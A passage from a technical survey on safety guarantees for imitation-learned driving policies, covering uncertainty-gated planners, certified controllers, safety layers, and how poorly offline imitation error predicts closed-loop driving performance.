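| Slow down behind it | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

With network 1 alone, the car would pass on the left. Choosing the path with the highest average score would take it past on the right. Comparing paths by their lowest score would make it slow down, because no network rates slowing down as very unlikely. The average is also fairly cautious because the scores are logarithms of probabilities. If one network gives a path a probability close to zero, that network's score for the path is a large negative number that can outweigh several good ones.

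The variance of the K scores for a path measures the planner's uncertainty about that path. In the table, the variance is 12.7 for passing on the left, 8 for passing on the right and 0 for slowing down.

Filos and colleagues built a benchmark in CARLA, called CARNOVEL, to test the method on scenes unlike the training data. The networks learned from the autopilot in one town and then drove in places with features that town lacks, such as roundabouts and hills. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction. The best-case planner in the table uses the same ensemble but takes the highest score.

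| Scenes | One network | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns (70 runs) | 74% | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills (40 runs) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts (50 runs) | 20% | 6% | 38% | 42% |
| Busy town (110 runs) | 47% | 51% | 65% | 63% |

The best-case planner did no better overall than a single network, so the gain comes from how the planner combines the scores. The standard errors, as high as 14 percentage points for the turns and 23 for the busy town, are too large to tell which of the two cautious objectives is better. Caution made the planner more robust to unfamiliar roads, but with either objective it still failed in more than half of the roundabout runs.

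Filos and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could give early warning of a crash. They collected 50 crashes for each method and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before each one, a window based on studies of drivers' reaction times. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning signal, but the likelihood from a single network was not. This supports using several networks even when the planner could work with one.

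### Asking an expert on the road

The adaptive version, AdaRIP, calls for help when the cautious plan is still too doubtful. At each step it works as follows:

1. The planner finds the best path under the worst-case or averaged objective.
2. If the variance of the networks' scores for this path is above a threshold τ, it asks the expert for a path.
3. The car follows the expert's path, and the networks train on it straight away.
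4. If the variance is below τ, the car follows its own path.

AdaRIP resembles a version of DAgger that queries the expert only when the model is uncertain, except that AdaRIP learns after deployment. On the tasks where the basic method, RIP, had done worst, AdaRIP's success rate rose with more expert demonstrations. Filos and colleagues warn that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and can forget what it learned earlier.

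Forgetting is a particular problem for a safety claim. Each update changes the networks, so earlier tests no longer apply to the policy in the car, and the designers calibrated the threshold on the old ensemble. The experiments also relied on an expert that responds immediately, CARLA's autopilot. For a car with no expert to query, Filos and colleagues suggest switching to a safe default policy, but they don't test one.

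### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Recent planners tend to build uncertainty into the choice of path, as robust imitative planning does, but they often measure a different kind. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, use cameras alone to draw a map of the surroundings from above. For each pixel, the network estimates the probability p that a car can drive there. The entropy H of this estimate runs from 0, when p is 0 or 1, to 1, when p is 0.5. The pixel's safety score is

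$$S = p\,(1-H) + 0.5\,H$$

The score is 0.95 when p = 0.99 but only 0.71 when p = 0.9. A path's score is that of its worst pixel, so one uncertain pixel is enough to make the planner choose another route. As a side effect, the planner tended to leave its lane to avoid uncertain areas, and Ryu and colleagues had to add a training penalty that keeps the car near the lane centre when the expert would be there.

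*Mimir* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far off the car's goal may be. The system picks one of 8,192 candidate points for the car to reach in four seconds, then refines it. Earlier planners treated such a point as exact, so an error in it could pull the whole path off the road. Mimir models the possible error with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. A small network converts this estimate into a weight that controls how strongly the goal's surroundings influence the path.

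Both teams report the best results so far on versions of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings in which the other road users don't react to the car. But both methods mainly estimate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from causes such as occlusion, sensor noise and the variety of human driving. These estimates can make a planner more careful at a blind corner, but a high estimate is not a sign that the scene is unfamiliar. Both systems use the estimates to change the car's path, but not to trigger a stop or a handover.

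The stair-climbing robot of Dong and colleagues estimates both kinds of uncertainty with a single network. For each point on the planned path, the network outputs a position and a probability distribution around it. This distribution was too narrow on new staircases, so Dong and colleagues corrected it with recordings kept out of training. If a region that should contain the right position 90% of the time contains it less often in these recordings, the robot uses a larger region. The correction assumes that errors on these recordings are about as large as errors in use. The robot's motion planner measures each miss in units of the predicted spread. The penalty for passing 30 centimetres from a point is nine times as large when the spread is 10 centimetres as when it is 30. The robot therefore stays close to points with a small predicted spread and has more freedom near the others.

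### A guarantee for a policy that may stop

None of these planners comes with a theorem about what happens in a new environment. Goel and colleagues prove one for a policy that is allowed to stop, which they call selective imitation. They assume two sets of recordings. One shows the expert's states and actions in the old environment, and the other shows only the states, from the same expert in the new environment. Dashcam videos from another city are their example of the second set, since they show where drivers went but not how they moved the wheel. The guarantee has two parts:

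- Completeness: in the old environment, the policy stops in at most a share ε of drives.
- Soundness: in the new environment, the policy's expected cost before it stops exceeds the expert's over the same stretch by at most ε.

For a deterministic expert, the SeqRejectron algorithm keeps every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions and picks one of them to drive. It also selects a small group of validators from these candidates. The car stops the first time any validator outputs a different action from the driving policy.

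SeqRejectron is similar to an ensemble-based gate but chooses its members differently. Networks trained from random starting weights may happen to agree in a dangerous place. SeqRejectron uses recordings from the new environment to search for validators that will disagree early enough. The expert is one of the candidates, so if some validator disagrees no later than the expert would, the car stops before it departs from the expert's behaviour.

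Nobody knows which candidate is the expert, so the validators have to work against all of them. The proof first uses symmetry to show that if K + 1 candidates are drawn at random from the same distribution, the chance that a particular one is the first to disagree is at most 1/(K + 1), or 5% with K = 19 validators. A theorem from game theory then extends the result from a random candidate to every candidate. The number of validators needed depends on the desired accuracy, not on the length of the drive.

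The guarantee needs a great deal of data. With a million candidate policies, a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, and the theorem's main accuracy setting at 5%, it takes about 156,000 recorded drives to guarantee a stopping rate below 5% in the old environment. With the same number of drives from the new environment, the limit on the extra cost is about 17% of the largest cost a drive can have. If the cost records only whether the car crashed, the policy's crash probability before stopping could exceed the expert's by about 17 percentage points. Actual results would probably be much better than these worst-case limits, but that is not guaranteed. A neural network also represents far more than a million candidate policies.

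Human drivers vary, so a validator would disagree slightly at every step. For experts like these, the algorithm adds up the differences between the two policies' action probabilities and stops when the sum passes a threshold. Halving ε then takes at least eight times as many labelled drives, even for a single decision.

The assumption that one candidate matches the expert exactly is also doubtful for driving. Goel and colleagues have a version without this assumption, but its bounds include a term of the order of √Δ, where Δ is the share of drives on which the best candidate departs from the expert at least once. If Δ is 1%, the term is around 10%. For a continuous steering angle, Δ is close to 1, so the bounds are useless, as are the earlier ones that count disagreements.

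Stops are the other drawback. Completeness applies only to the old environment. In the new one, Goel and colleagues can limit the stopping rate only if the two environments don't differ too much. Otherwise the car could stop on every drive without violating the guarantee. The basic version also assigns no penalty to a stop, even in the fast lane of a highway. A second version counts penalties over the whole drive, assuming that the expert takes over as soon as the policy stops. It therefore covers the danger that the policy leaves the expert in a situation with no safe way out.

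The only experiment used a simulated lunar lander and added wind to change the environment. With a suitable threshold, the policy rarely handed over control in still air and handed it over much more often in wind. Goel and colleagues chose the validators by a simpler method than the one in the theorem, so the guarantee does not cover this test.

### Whether the fallback can act in time

An alarm helps only if the car can compute it fast enough. In 2018, Amini and colleagues could run their steering network in real time on a car's own computer, but larger networks are harder to run at that speed. Lee and colleagues found that repeated dropout passes are slow when run one after another and difficult to run in parallel. Xing and colleagues object to the amount of computation ensembles need, and Dong and colleagues chose a single network to avoid the delay.

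Shortcuts that save computing time can fail in the situations where the uncertainty is needed. Filos and colleagues tried choosing from a fixed library of 64 paths instead of optimising the path step by step. This was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but it was no use in unfamiliar ones. The library came from the expert's training drives, so it probably lacked the paths that a new road layout requires. Mimir saves time by running its slower goal module less often and reusing the last uncertainty estimate in between, which works as long as nothing changes suddenly.

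Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because a car that makes ten decisions per second makes 36,000 in an hour. If its gate gives a false alarm on one decision in a thousand, that is 36 per hour, although many would come in clusters and cause fewer separate stops. Michelmore and colleagues describe the choice of thresholds as a trade-off between autonomy and safety. AdaRIP sets its threshold so that the alarm misses a fixed share of dangerous moments, which does not limit false alarms. The CARLA obstacle test had no needless stops, but this is weak evidence that they are rare. If the margin of 0.05 applies to those stops too, up to one in twenty approaches could include one, which at 40 metres per approach means a needless stop as often as every 800 metres.

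How much warning a fallback needs depends mostly on whether it is a person. At 20 metres per second, a driver who takes four seconds to react travels 80 metres before braking, then another 33 metres while braking firmly at 6 metres per second squared. An automatic brake needs little more than the 33 metres. In the obstacle test, the vehicle was 40 metres away, so an automatic brake could have stopped the car from that speed, while that driver would have hit the vehicle before touching the pedal. Braking first and requesting a human afterwards is therefore the right response to a severe warning.

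Steering leaves even less time. In the one-line model, a push of 5 centimetres per step took the car out of its lane in under two seconds unless the car steered back. To keep the car in its lane for the four seconds a human needs to take over, the push must be below 2.1 centimetres per step with a = 1, and below 2 millimetres with a = 1.1. Even these limits assume the alarm goes off at the first wrong step. A controller that takes over at the next step can handle much larger errors if it can steer the car back.

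Slowing down early gives a human more time to take over. Halving the speed from 20 to 10 metres per second doubles the time before a one-degree heading error takes the car out of its lane, from 2.4 to 4.9 seconds. A mild warning that only slows the car can therefore make a later takeover possible, if uncertainty rises early enough to trigger the warning.

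## Third view: prove that a bounded discrepancy keeps the car safe

Control theorists try to calculate how wrong a policy can be before the car leaves its lane. They treat the discrepancy between the policy and the expert as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and work out how strong a disturbance the expert could cope with. High uncertainty can warn that a policy may be wrong, but it does not show this limit.

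### The tolerated discrepancy

In any state x, the policy's action is the expert's action plus some error:

$$\pi(x) = \pi^*(x) + \delta(x)$$

When the policy drives, the car therefore moves exactly as if the expert were driving with a disturbance δ(x) added to each command. The proof first shows that the car stays in the safe set under the expert as long as the disturbance never exceeds some size η. It then shows that the policy's discrepancy, the size of δ(x), is at most η in every state of the safe set. The tolerated discrepancy is the largest η for which the first part holds.

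In the one-line model of the car with a = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds b/(1 − a), so to keep it within the 0.85 m margin, the push b can be at most 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 m per step. If the car is at the edge of its margin, the expert's correction reduces the deviation to 0.765 m, and a push of 0.085 m returns it to 0.85 m. The limit is smaller when the expert corrects more slowly. It is 0.0425 m per step with a = 0.95 and 0.0085 m with a = 0.99, and with a = 1 no constant push is safe.

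Here the factor a describes the car under the expert, whereas earlier it depended on how the policy steers when the car is off-centre. Whatever the policy does differently from the expert now counts as discrepancy. This works only because the second part of the proof covers every state in the safe set, including those the expert never visits. A small average discrepancy is not enough, even on the policy's own drives, because a single push of 10 cm at the edge of the margin takes the car out of its lane.

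*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a more general version for systems that are contracting under the expert. In a contracting system, two cars that start in different states and both follow the expert come closer together over time. If they start in the same state and a disturbance acts on only one of them, the distance between them after time t is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\theta\lambda}}\,\sqrt{1-e^{-\lambda t}}\;\cdot\;(\text{largest disturbance so far})$$

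where λ is the rate at which the cars converge and θ is a positive constant from the proof. Like b/(1 − a), this bound levels off however long the drive, and it is proportional to the largest disturbance. Doubling the discrepancy doubles the room the car needs.

### A robust expert and its learned copy

Nobody knows how large a discrepancy from a human driver can be tolerated, so the expert in these proofs is usually a program. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) used a model predictive controller as the expert and designed it to tolerate a discrepancy they chose. Such a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. It can keep the state and its own commands within limits, but it is slow. In their example, it took 0.71 seconds per decision on average, while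 a network that imitated it took 3 milliseconds.

To make the expert robust, they have it plan with stricter limits than the real ones. The planned state k steps ahead must stay inside a fraction $1-\epsilon_k$ of the permitted range, where

$$\epsilon_k = \epsilon\,(1+\sqrt{\rho}+\dots+\sqrt{\rho}^{\,k-1})$$

The number ε is proportional to the permitted error η, and √ρ measures how quickly a suitable controller can bring two nearby paths together. The sum is the same as in the one-line model, with √ρ in place of a. In the lane example, with a = 0.9 and pushes of up to 5 cm, the planned path would have to leave room for all the errors that could build up, by staying 5 cm inside the margin one step ahead, 9.5 cm two steps ahead and about 33 cm ten steps ahead.

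Hertneck and colleagues prove that if every command applied is within η of the one this expert chose, the system respects every limit from any start for which the expert can find a plan. Under the same condition, the system also settles into a small region around its target. Both results therefore hold for a network that always stays within η of the expert.

It is hard to prove that a trained network meets this condition in every state, so they test it on samples. They draw random starting states, let the network control the system from each one, and compare its command with the expert's at every step. A run passes if the discrepancy never exceeds η before the system reaches a region where a simple controller can take over safely. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to be from the true one, to conclude with 99% confidence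 that at least 99% of random starts are safe. The true share may be higher, because a run that exceeds η does not necessarily break a limit.

This test used a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, and the command was the coolant flow. The permitted error was 0.0051 on a range of 2, or about 0.25%. That is strict but achievable, whereas an older robust design would have permitted at most $10^{-41}$. The network learned from 1.6 million expert decisions, and the whole procedure took about 500 hours on an ordinary computer. For a car, the conclusion would also depend on how the starting states are chosen. Hertneck and colleagues drew them evenly from all the states in which the expert could find a plan, but real traffic does not produce states that way.

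### Certifying the policy directly

Another approach is to analyse the car and the network together, without asking how much error the expert tolerates. *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) does this with a Lyapunov function, a number V, calculated from the state, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the car must approach the target. In the one-line model with a = 0.9 and no push, V could be the square of the deviation, which falls by 19% per step.

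The network's nonlinear units make the proof difficult. Yin and colleagues enclose each unit's curve between two straight lines and prove that V falls for every curve between them. For inputs v between -1 and 1, tanh, a common choice of unit, lies between the lines 0.76v and v. For inputs between -3 and 3, the first line flattens to 0.33v. Restricting the proof to a smaller range of states therefore tightens the bounds on the network, but the proof then covers fewer states.

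The result is a region of starting states inside the permitted limits from which the car converges to its target without breaking a limit. The policy is trained both to match the expert and to make this region large, but these goals conflict, so a larger certified region makes the imitation somewhat less accurate. The safety claim no longer depends on the discrepancy, so a certified policy can differ considerably from its expert. Yin and colleagues found that it can even be more stable than a poor expert. They applied the method to a pendulum, an aircraft and car steering, in each case assuming linear and fully known dynamics.

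Vu and colleagues use a similar certificate during training and data collection for a steering policy. Their loss has three parts:

$$\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{im}} + \beta\,L_{Q} - \rho\,\log \mu$$

The first part is the mean squared discrepancy. The second is how much the policy's steering command worsens the expert's best plan on average. The third keeps the policy away from the limit of what can be certified. The certificate requires the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix to be negative, and μ is its distance below zero. As μ shrinks from 0.03 to 0.003 and then to 0.00003, the term −log μ rises from 3.5 to 5.8 and then to 10.4, and it grows without bound as μ approaches zero.

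If a training step still produces a policy without a certificate, a projection replaces its weights with the nearest certified weights. Data collection works like DAgger, except that only certified policies may drive. A newly trained policy without a certificate must therefore get one, through projection or further training with the −log μ term, before the next round.

### The small-vehicle experiment

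Vu and colleagues tested six policies on a small vehicle on an indoor track. A camera detected the lane, software calculated the vehicle's position in it, and a network with two hidden layers of 32 units set the steering. The expert planned ten steps ahead.

| Controller | Distance from the path (root mean square) | Certificate margin μ |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4.15 cm | – |
| Cloning | 5.65 cm | 0.0214 |
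| Cloning with certified DAgger | 4.66 cm | 0.0249 |
| Plan-based loss | 5.58 cm | 0.0278 |
| Plan-based loss with certified DAgger | 3.94 cm | 0.0307 |
| Combined loss | 4.30 cm | 0.0316 |
| Combined loss with certified DAgger | 3.88 cm | 0.0362 |

Certified DAgger improved tracking under every loss, and two of the policies followed the path more closely than the expert did. The cloned policy with DAgger had the smallest average steering discrepancy, 1.82 degrees, and its commands worsened the expert's plan the least, but three other policies tracked the path better. So neither measure of imitation reliably predicted deviation from the path, although some of the differences are only a few millimetres and the results don't include the spread across repeated runs.

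The experiment provides less evidence about the value of the certificate, because all six policies had one, including the cloned policy, and there was no uncertified policy for comparison. The expert also served as a safety supervisor and could take over during data collection. The vehicle moved at 0.15 metres per second and received a command every 20 milliseconds, so it travelled 3 millimetres between commands, whereas a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 40 centimetres.

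The proof also describes a slightly different controller from the one on the vehicle. It assumes that the network receives the car's offset, its heading error and the rate at which each changes. The network on the vehicle received the offset and heading error but not their rates of change. It also received the speed, its previous steering command and the curvature of the road at four points. It is not obvious how the certificate applies to a network with these inputs.

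### Stability, staying in the lane and avoiding others

The theorem of Vu and colleagues proves stability, meaning that deviations die out in the absence of disturbances, but it does not prove that the car stays in its lane. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 60 cm off-centre and points 2 degrees outwards. It moves outwards at about 70 cm per second and crosses the remaining 25 cm in 0.36 seconds. A stable controller that needs half a second to reverse this motion will let the car leave the lane before bringing it back. The expert in this experiment does not guarantee lane limits either, because it strictly enforces only its steering limits and merely penalises violations of its limits on the car's state.

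A car can also stay in its lane without returning to the centre, as in the earlier example where it settles 50 cm to one side when a = 0.9 and b = 5 cm. A set is invariant if a car that starts in it never leaves. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, shows that a region around the target is invariant if it is large enough for the greatest possible disturbance. In the lane example, a band that extends at least 50 cm on each side of the centre is invariant under 5 cm pushes, and a narrower one is not. Hertneck and colleagues and Yin and colleagues prove this kind of property for fixed limits, in addition to stability.

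Avoiding other road users requires a further proof, because the safe set moves with them. Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second and the one in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, stopping after 25 metres. The car behind reacts after 0.1 seconds, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and needs about 35 metres, so the gap must be at least 10 metres. If the car in front could stop instantly, for example by hitting something, the gap would have to be 35 metres. Any guarantee about collisions therefore depends on an assumption about what others can do. Acerbo and colleagues assumed in their training penalty that the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, which is no longer true once that vehicle brakes.

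### Safety layers

A safety layer checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, count an action as safe only if some fallback manoeuvre, such as an emergency brake or a swerve, would still avoid every collision afterwards. This must hold whatever the other vehicles do within fixed limits on their speed and acceleration. At each step the system works as follows:

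1. The policy proposes an acceleration forwards or backwards and one to the side.
2. The layer divides all possible actions into small boxes and finds the boxes in which every action is safe.
3. If the proposed action is in a safe box, it goes through unchanged. If not, the layer moves it into the nearest safe box.
4. If no box is safe, the car carries out the fallback manoeuvre that it stored at the previous step.

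If the car has a safe action at the first step, it also has a stored fallback manoeuvre. At every later step, it can either take a new safe action or continue the stored manoeuvre, so the guarantee still holds.

The layer can't test every action in a box separately, so one version tests only the action at the centre and uses a limit on how quickly the worst-case clearance can change as the action changes. If the clearance is 3 metres and falls by at most 2 metres for each metre per second squared of difference in acceleration, then every action within 1.5 metres per second squared of the centre is safe. The general limit in the proof can grow exponentially with the number of steps the layer looks ahead, and the layer could then prove only a tiny area around each tested action safe. A second version tests the corners of each box, but its proof requires linear dynamics.

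It is simpler to train a policy without the safety layer and add the layer afterwards, but the policy then never learns to handle the layer's interventions. In an example by Geiger and Straehle, a policy sometimes gets too close to the car in front and has learned to recover by passing through an unsafe state. The layer blocks that recovery and sends the car to the side strip. The policy never encountered the side strip in training, and the car stays there for the rest of the drive. Geiger and Straehle prove that, in the worst case, the extra cost then grows with the square of the drive's length, as in the old bound for cloning. If the layer is also used during training, the extra cost grows only linearly. Both results assume a finite number of states and actions and a driver who always acts safely.

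They tested the method on car paths recorded by drones above a straight stretch of highway. The base method was generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a second network to distinguish the policy's driving from the human's and trains the policy to make that network fail. In the table, each range covers the variants tested.

| Method | Crashes or road departures | Distance from the human's position after 4 s |
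|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11–13% | 1.22–1.32 m |
| Penalty for collisions in training | 11–22% | 1.35–1.50 m |
| Safety layer only in use | 0% | 1.72–1.78 m |
| Safety layer in training and use | 0% | 1.68–1.77 m |

The layer prevented all crashes but made the driving less human-like. A penalty in training did no better than no protection, perhaps because the dataset was small. Training with the layer was only slightly better than adding it afterwards, so the quadratic worst case did not occur here. The traffic was recorded and did not react to the car, and the test excluded starts that were already unsafe.

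Checking every action takes computing time in the car. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) moves this work into training. After each ordinary imitation step, several further steps pull the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. The trained network then drives without a filter. In simulated racing, the share of runs that broke a limit fell from 15% to 1%, with the same lap time as unconstrained imitation. The best version with a simple penalty broke a limit about six times as often. However, the conditions of the theorem did not hold in the racing task, so the 1% is a test result and not a proven bound. The improvement came from the data collected during training.

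### When the dynamics are uncertain

All these proofs rely on a model of how the car moves, so a wrong model can invalidate them. The steering equations that Vu and colleagues use include the car's mass, speed and tyre stiffness, so a certificate for one speed on dry asphalt may not hold at another speed or on a wet road. In the one-line model, if a slippery surface raises a from 0.9 to 0.95, the tolerated push falls by half.

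One reply is to correct for the difference while driving. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) separate the shift caused by the policy's own errors from the shift caused by an uncertain world. They address the first with Taylor series imitation learning, which matches both the expert's actions and how those actions change with the state. For the second, they add an adaptive controller that compensates for differences between the real system and the model. They demonstrate the combination on a drone that must avoid unsafe regions. An adaptive controller can compensate only for differences within certain limits, so the designers still need some idea of how wrong their model could be.

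Another approach is to learn the dynamics and account for the learned model's uncertainty in the proof. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) train a Bayesian neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. The policy is an ordinary network. They then calculate a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches a goal within N steps and stays in the safe set until then.

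The calculation runs backwards from the last step. It divides the state space into cells and gives each cell inside the goal a probability of 1. For each cell outside the goal, it searches for sets of network weights that move the system from any point in the cell to cells that already have a high bound. The new bound is the lowest bound among those cells times the total probability of the weights, with a small reduction for noise. If weights with a total probability of 95% lead from a cell into the goal, that cell's bound is 0.95. If 95% also lead from a second cell into the first, the second cell's bound is 0.90. Over 30 such steps the bound falls to 0.21, so it becomes very conservative on long drives.

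In a simulation where a simple car had to weave between triangular obstacles, all 100 test drives succeeded, but the certified lower bound on the probability of success averaged only 0.79. Training the policy to increase the bound raised the average to 0.86. In another task, with a sliding puck, the same kind of training raised the bound from 0.44 to 0.96 and the success rate from 74% to 99%. Some states directly behind an obstacle had a bound of 0 even though simulated runs from those states succeeded.

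Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that the bound depends on the accuracy of the learned model. If the Bayesian network is confidently wrong about the dynamics, the true probability of safety can be lower than the certified one. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables that the method divides into cells. For a simulated robot car with about 25 variables, they certified only one step.

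### Cameras and traffic

The number of variables is an even greater problem for a policy that steers from images. Hertneck and colleagues sampled their expert on a grid with about 1,600 points along each of two axes. With as many points along each axis, a grid for the steering model's four variables would have about 6.6 trillion points. A camera image has thousands of variables or more, and no equation describes how each pixel changes when the car moves.

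The usual answer is to separate seeing from steering, as on Vu and colleagues' vehicle. Software extracts a few quantities from the image, such as the offset from the lane centre, and the proof covers only what happens after that. An error in these quantities then uses up part of the margin. Suppose the software places the car 20 cm too far to one side, and the expert removes a tenth of the offset it perceives at each step. The model becomes

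$$d(t+1) = 0.9\,d(t) + 0.1 \times 0.2 + b$$

and the deviation approaches 0.2 + 10b metres. To keep it under 0.85 m, the push may be at most 6.5 cm instead of 8.5 cm. With a constant perception error of 85 cm, the car would reach the edge of its margin even if the policy copied the expert perfectly. The proof therefore needs a bound on the perception error too, and it is difficult to give one for every kind of weather, lighting and road marking.

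*To Do or Not to Do* (2026) combines such a proof with the idea of letting a policy act only in familiar states. The method searches for a set of states in which the camera images resemble the training data and the policy can be expected to succeed. A separate recovery signal keeps the robot inside this set. The robot can stay there indefinitely if, at every point on the set's edge, some available command moves it inwards or along the edge. The method assumes a known perception module, and the set is hard to find because it differs from policy to policy.

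Each vehicle in traffic adds several variables. Geiger and Straehle kept the problem small by treating movement along the road and across it separately, so that the places each vehicle could reach formed a simple rectangle. They say that their grid of actions is practical only when the actions have few dimensions. They also mention that the layer could be made less cautious by assuming that other drivers follow certain rules of responsible driving. This allows smaller gaps, but the guarantee then fails if somebody breaks the rules.

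Their proof also leaves out vehicles behind the car. If a following driver might ram the car on purpose, most highway situations could count as unsafe from the start, so they remove each vehicle from the simulation once it is behind the car. They argue that the car is not to blame for being hit from behind. But the fallback is often an emergency brake, which makes rear-end collisions more likely.

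## Fourth view: claim only what driving trials show

Researchers who hold the fourth view let the policy drive, count how often it fails, and claim only as much as the count supports. They do not use the models that proofs from dynamics require. They give little weight to a small discrepancy from the expert on recorded driving, because in experiments it has been a poor predictor of good driving.

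### Networks with low error that crash

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how poorly offline evaluation predicts driving performance. They trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, network depth and training method. An expert program handled the throttle and brake. Each network drove 25 trips in a town and weather missing from its training data, and its success rate was the share of trips it completed.

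A correlation of 0 means that two quantities have no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means that one determines the other exactly. The correlation between the mean squared steering error on recorded driving and the success rate was only 0.39 in absolute value, so the error accounts for about 15% of the variation in success. The correlation is weak partly because a success rate measured over 25 trips has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, and because the figure covers only the half of the networks with the lowest error, which narrows the range of errors.

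But noise cannot explain the most striking case, in which two networks had similar errors on the recordings, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. It typically crashed because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, and such brief mistakes hardly change the average error. More training data could even raise the error while improving the driving. When the data grew from 5 to 25 hours, the squared error in the training town rose from 0.0005 to 0.0007, while the success rate rose from 60% to 76%.

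The error was more informative when the test recordings included situations away from the expert's path. The correlation rose to 0.54 when they included drives with artificial steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when they included images from two side-facing cameras. In the one-line model, an ordinary log gives evidence about the push *b*, and these recordings also give some evidence about the growth factor *a*.

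Changing the error formula helped less. The average absolute error had a correlation of 0.61, and counting the frames in which the error exceeded a fixed fraction of the expert's steering gave 0.64. Surprisingly, adding up errors over successive steps brought no further improvement, although it should distinguish a constant turn from one that alternates between left and right.

### When better imitation means worse driving

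In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found a negative relationship between planners' open-loop and closed-loop scores. They tested planners in 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each, using nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how well a planner predicts the human's path over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score measures progress and comfort, and usually drops to zero for a scenario if the car causes a collision. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

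| Planner | How it works | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rules | 38 | 77 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules plus a learned correction | 84 | 92 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula more than twenty years old that follows the centre of a lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. It drove better than every learned planner in the table. PDM-Open predicted the human's path best, even though it had no information about other vehicles. Its only inputs were the lane's centreline and the car's own recent motion.

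A planner's open-loop score can improve without any change in its driving. PDM-Hybrid takes the path from PDM-Closed and uses a network to correct only the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's steering controller uses only the first two seconds, so the correction doubles the open-loop score but doesn't change the driving. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which rewarded both open-loop and closed-loop scores.

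The negative relationship comes partly from how the planners are scored. A planner loses open-loop points for picking a different lane from the human, even though that choice may be safe. PDM-Closed also chooses its path with a formula that closely resembles the closed-loop score, which helps it in this test. And the closed-loop score is an imperfect measure of safety. Replaying the human's path scored 94 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements but only 80 when they reacted to the car. The results still show that measuring a planner's closeness to the human path is no substitute for letting it drive.

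### A better score from recordings

Researchers keep looking for a score that can predict trial results from recordings, because recordings are much cheaper and safer than trials. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, give more weight to errors in frames where the network is uncertain. They multiply each frame's error by $u^\gamma$, where u is the variance of the network's outputs under Monte Carlo dropout and γ is a constant. They then average the weighted errors and combine several such averages. With γ = 1, an error in a frame with a variance of 2.0 counts 500 times as much as the same error in a frame with a variance of 0.004.

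The study tested 82 models on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. The driving score multiplied the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The two formulas that had done best in 2018 correlated with this score at only 0.22 and 0.56. The best earlier measure reached 0.61. The uncertainty-weighted error reached 0.69 with dropout and 0.80 with an ensemble.

Even a correlation of 0.80 leaves about a third of the variation in driving unexplained. The 82 models were also closely related. Many were the same network saved at different stages of training or run with 10% to 30% of its units switched off, so it is less clear how well the method would rank unrelated designs. In one check, Aich and colleagues took the weights for all the models from a single network and obtained correlations of 0.67 and 0.73, which suggests that the weights mostly mark frames that are difficult for any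 of these networks. In real-world tests with small vehicles, the weighted error was the best predictor of the driving score in short staged scenarios, but the plain average error predicted it better on longer outdoor routes.

A policy with low error can also drive well. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, cloned the simulator's autopilot from 3.3 hours of recordings. The average steering error on later parts of the same recordings was about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. The policy then drove for hours without a collision, including on routes outside the training data. But the roads had no other traffic, and the policy received the lane's path from the simulator's exact map. Kieto watched these drives without logging them and calls the result an observation rather than a measurement.

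### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a policy fails on an unknown share p of drives, and n drives give an observed share $\hat p$. If the drives are independent and all come from the same conditions, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed share is far from the true one:

$$P(|\hat p - p| > \theta) \le 2e^{-2n\theta^2}$$

For a margin θ of 0.05 and a 5% chance of being wrong, the right-hand side must equal 0.05. Solving for n gives

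$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} = 737.8$$

or 738 drives. Michelmore and colleagues use this formula to fix the number of simulated drives before a test begins. Precision is expensive because θ appears squared. A margin of 0.01 takes 18,445 drives and a margin of 0.001 about 1.8 million.

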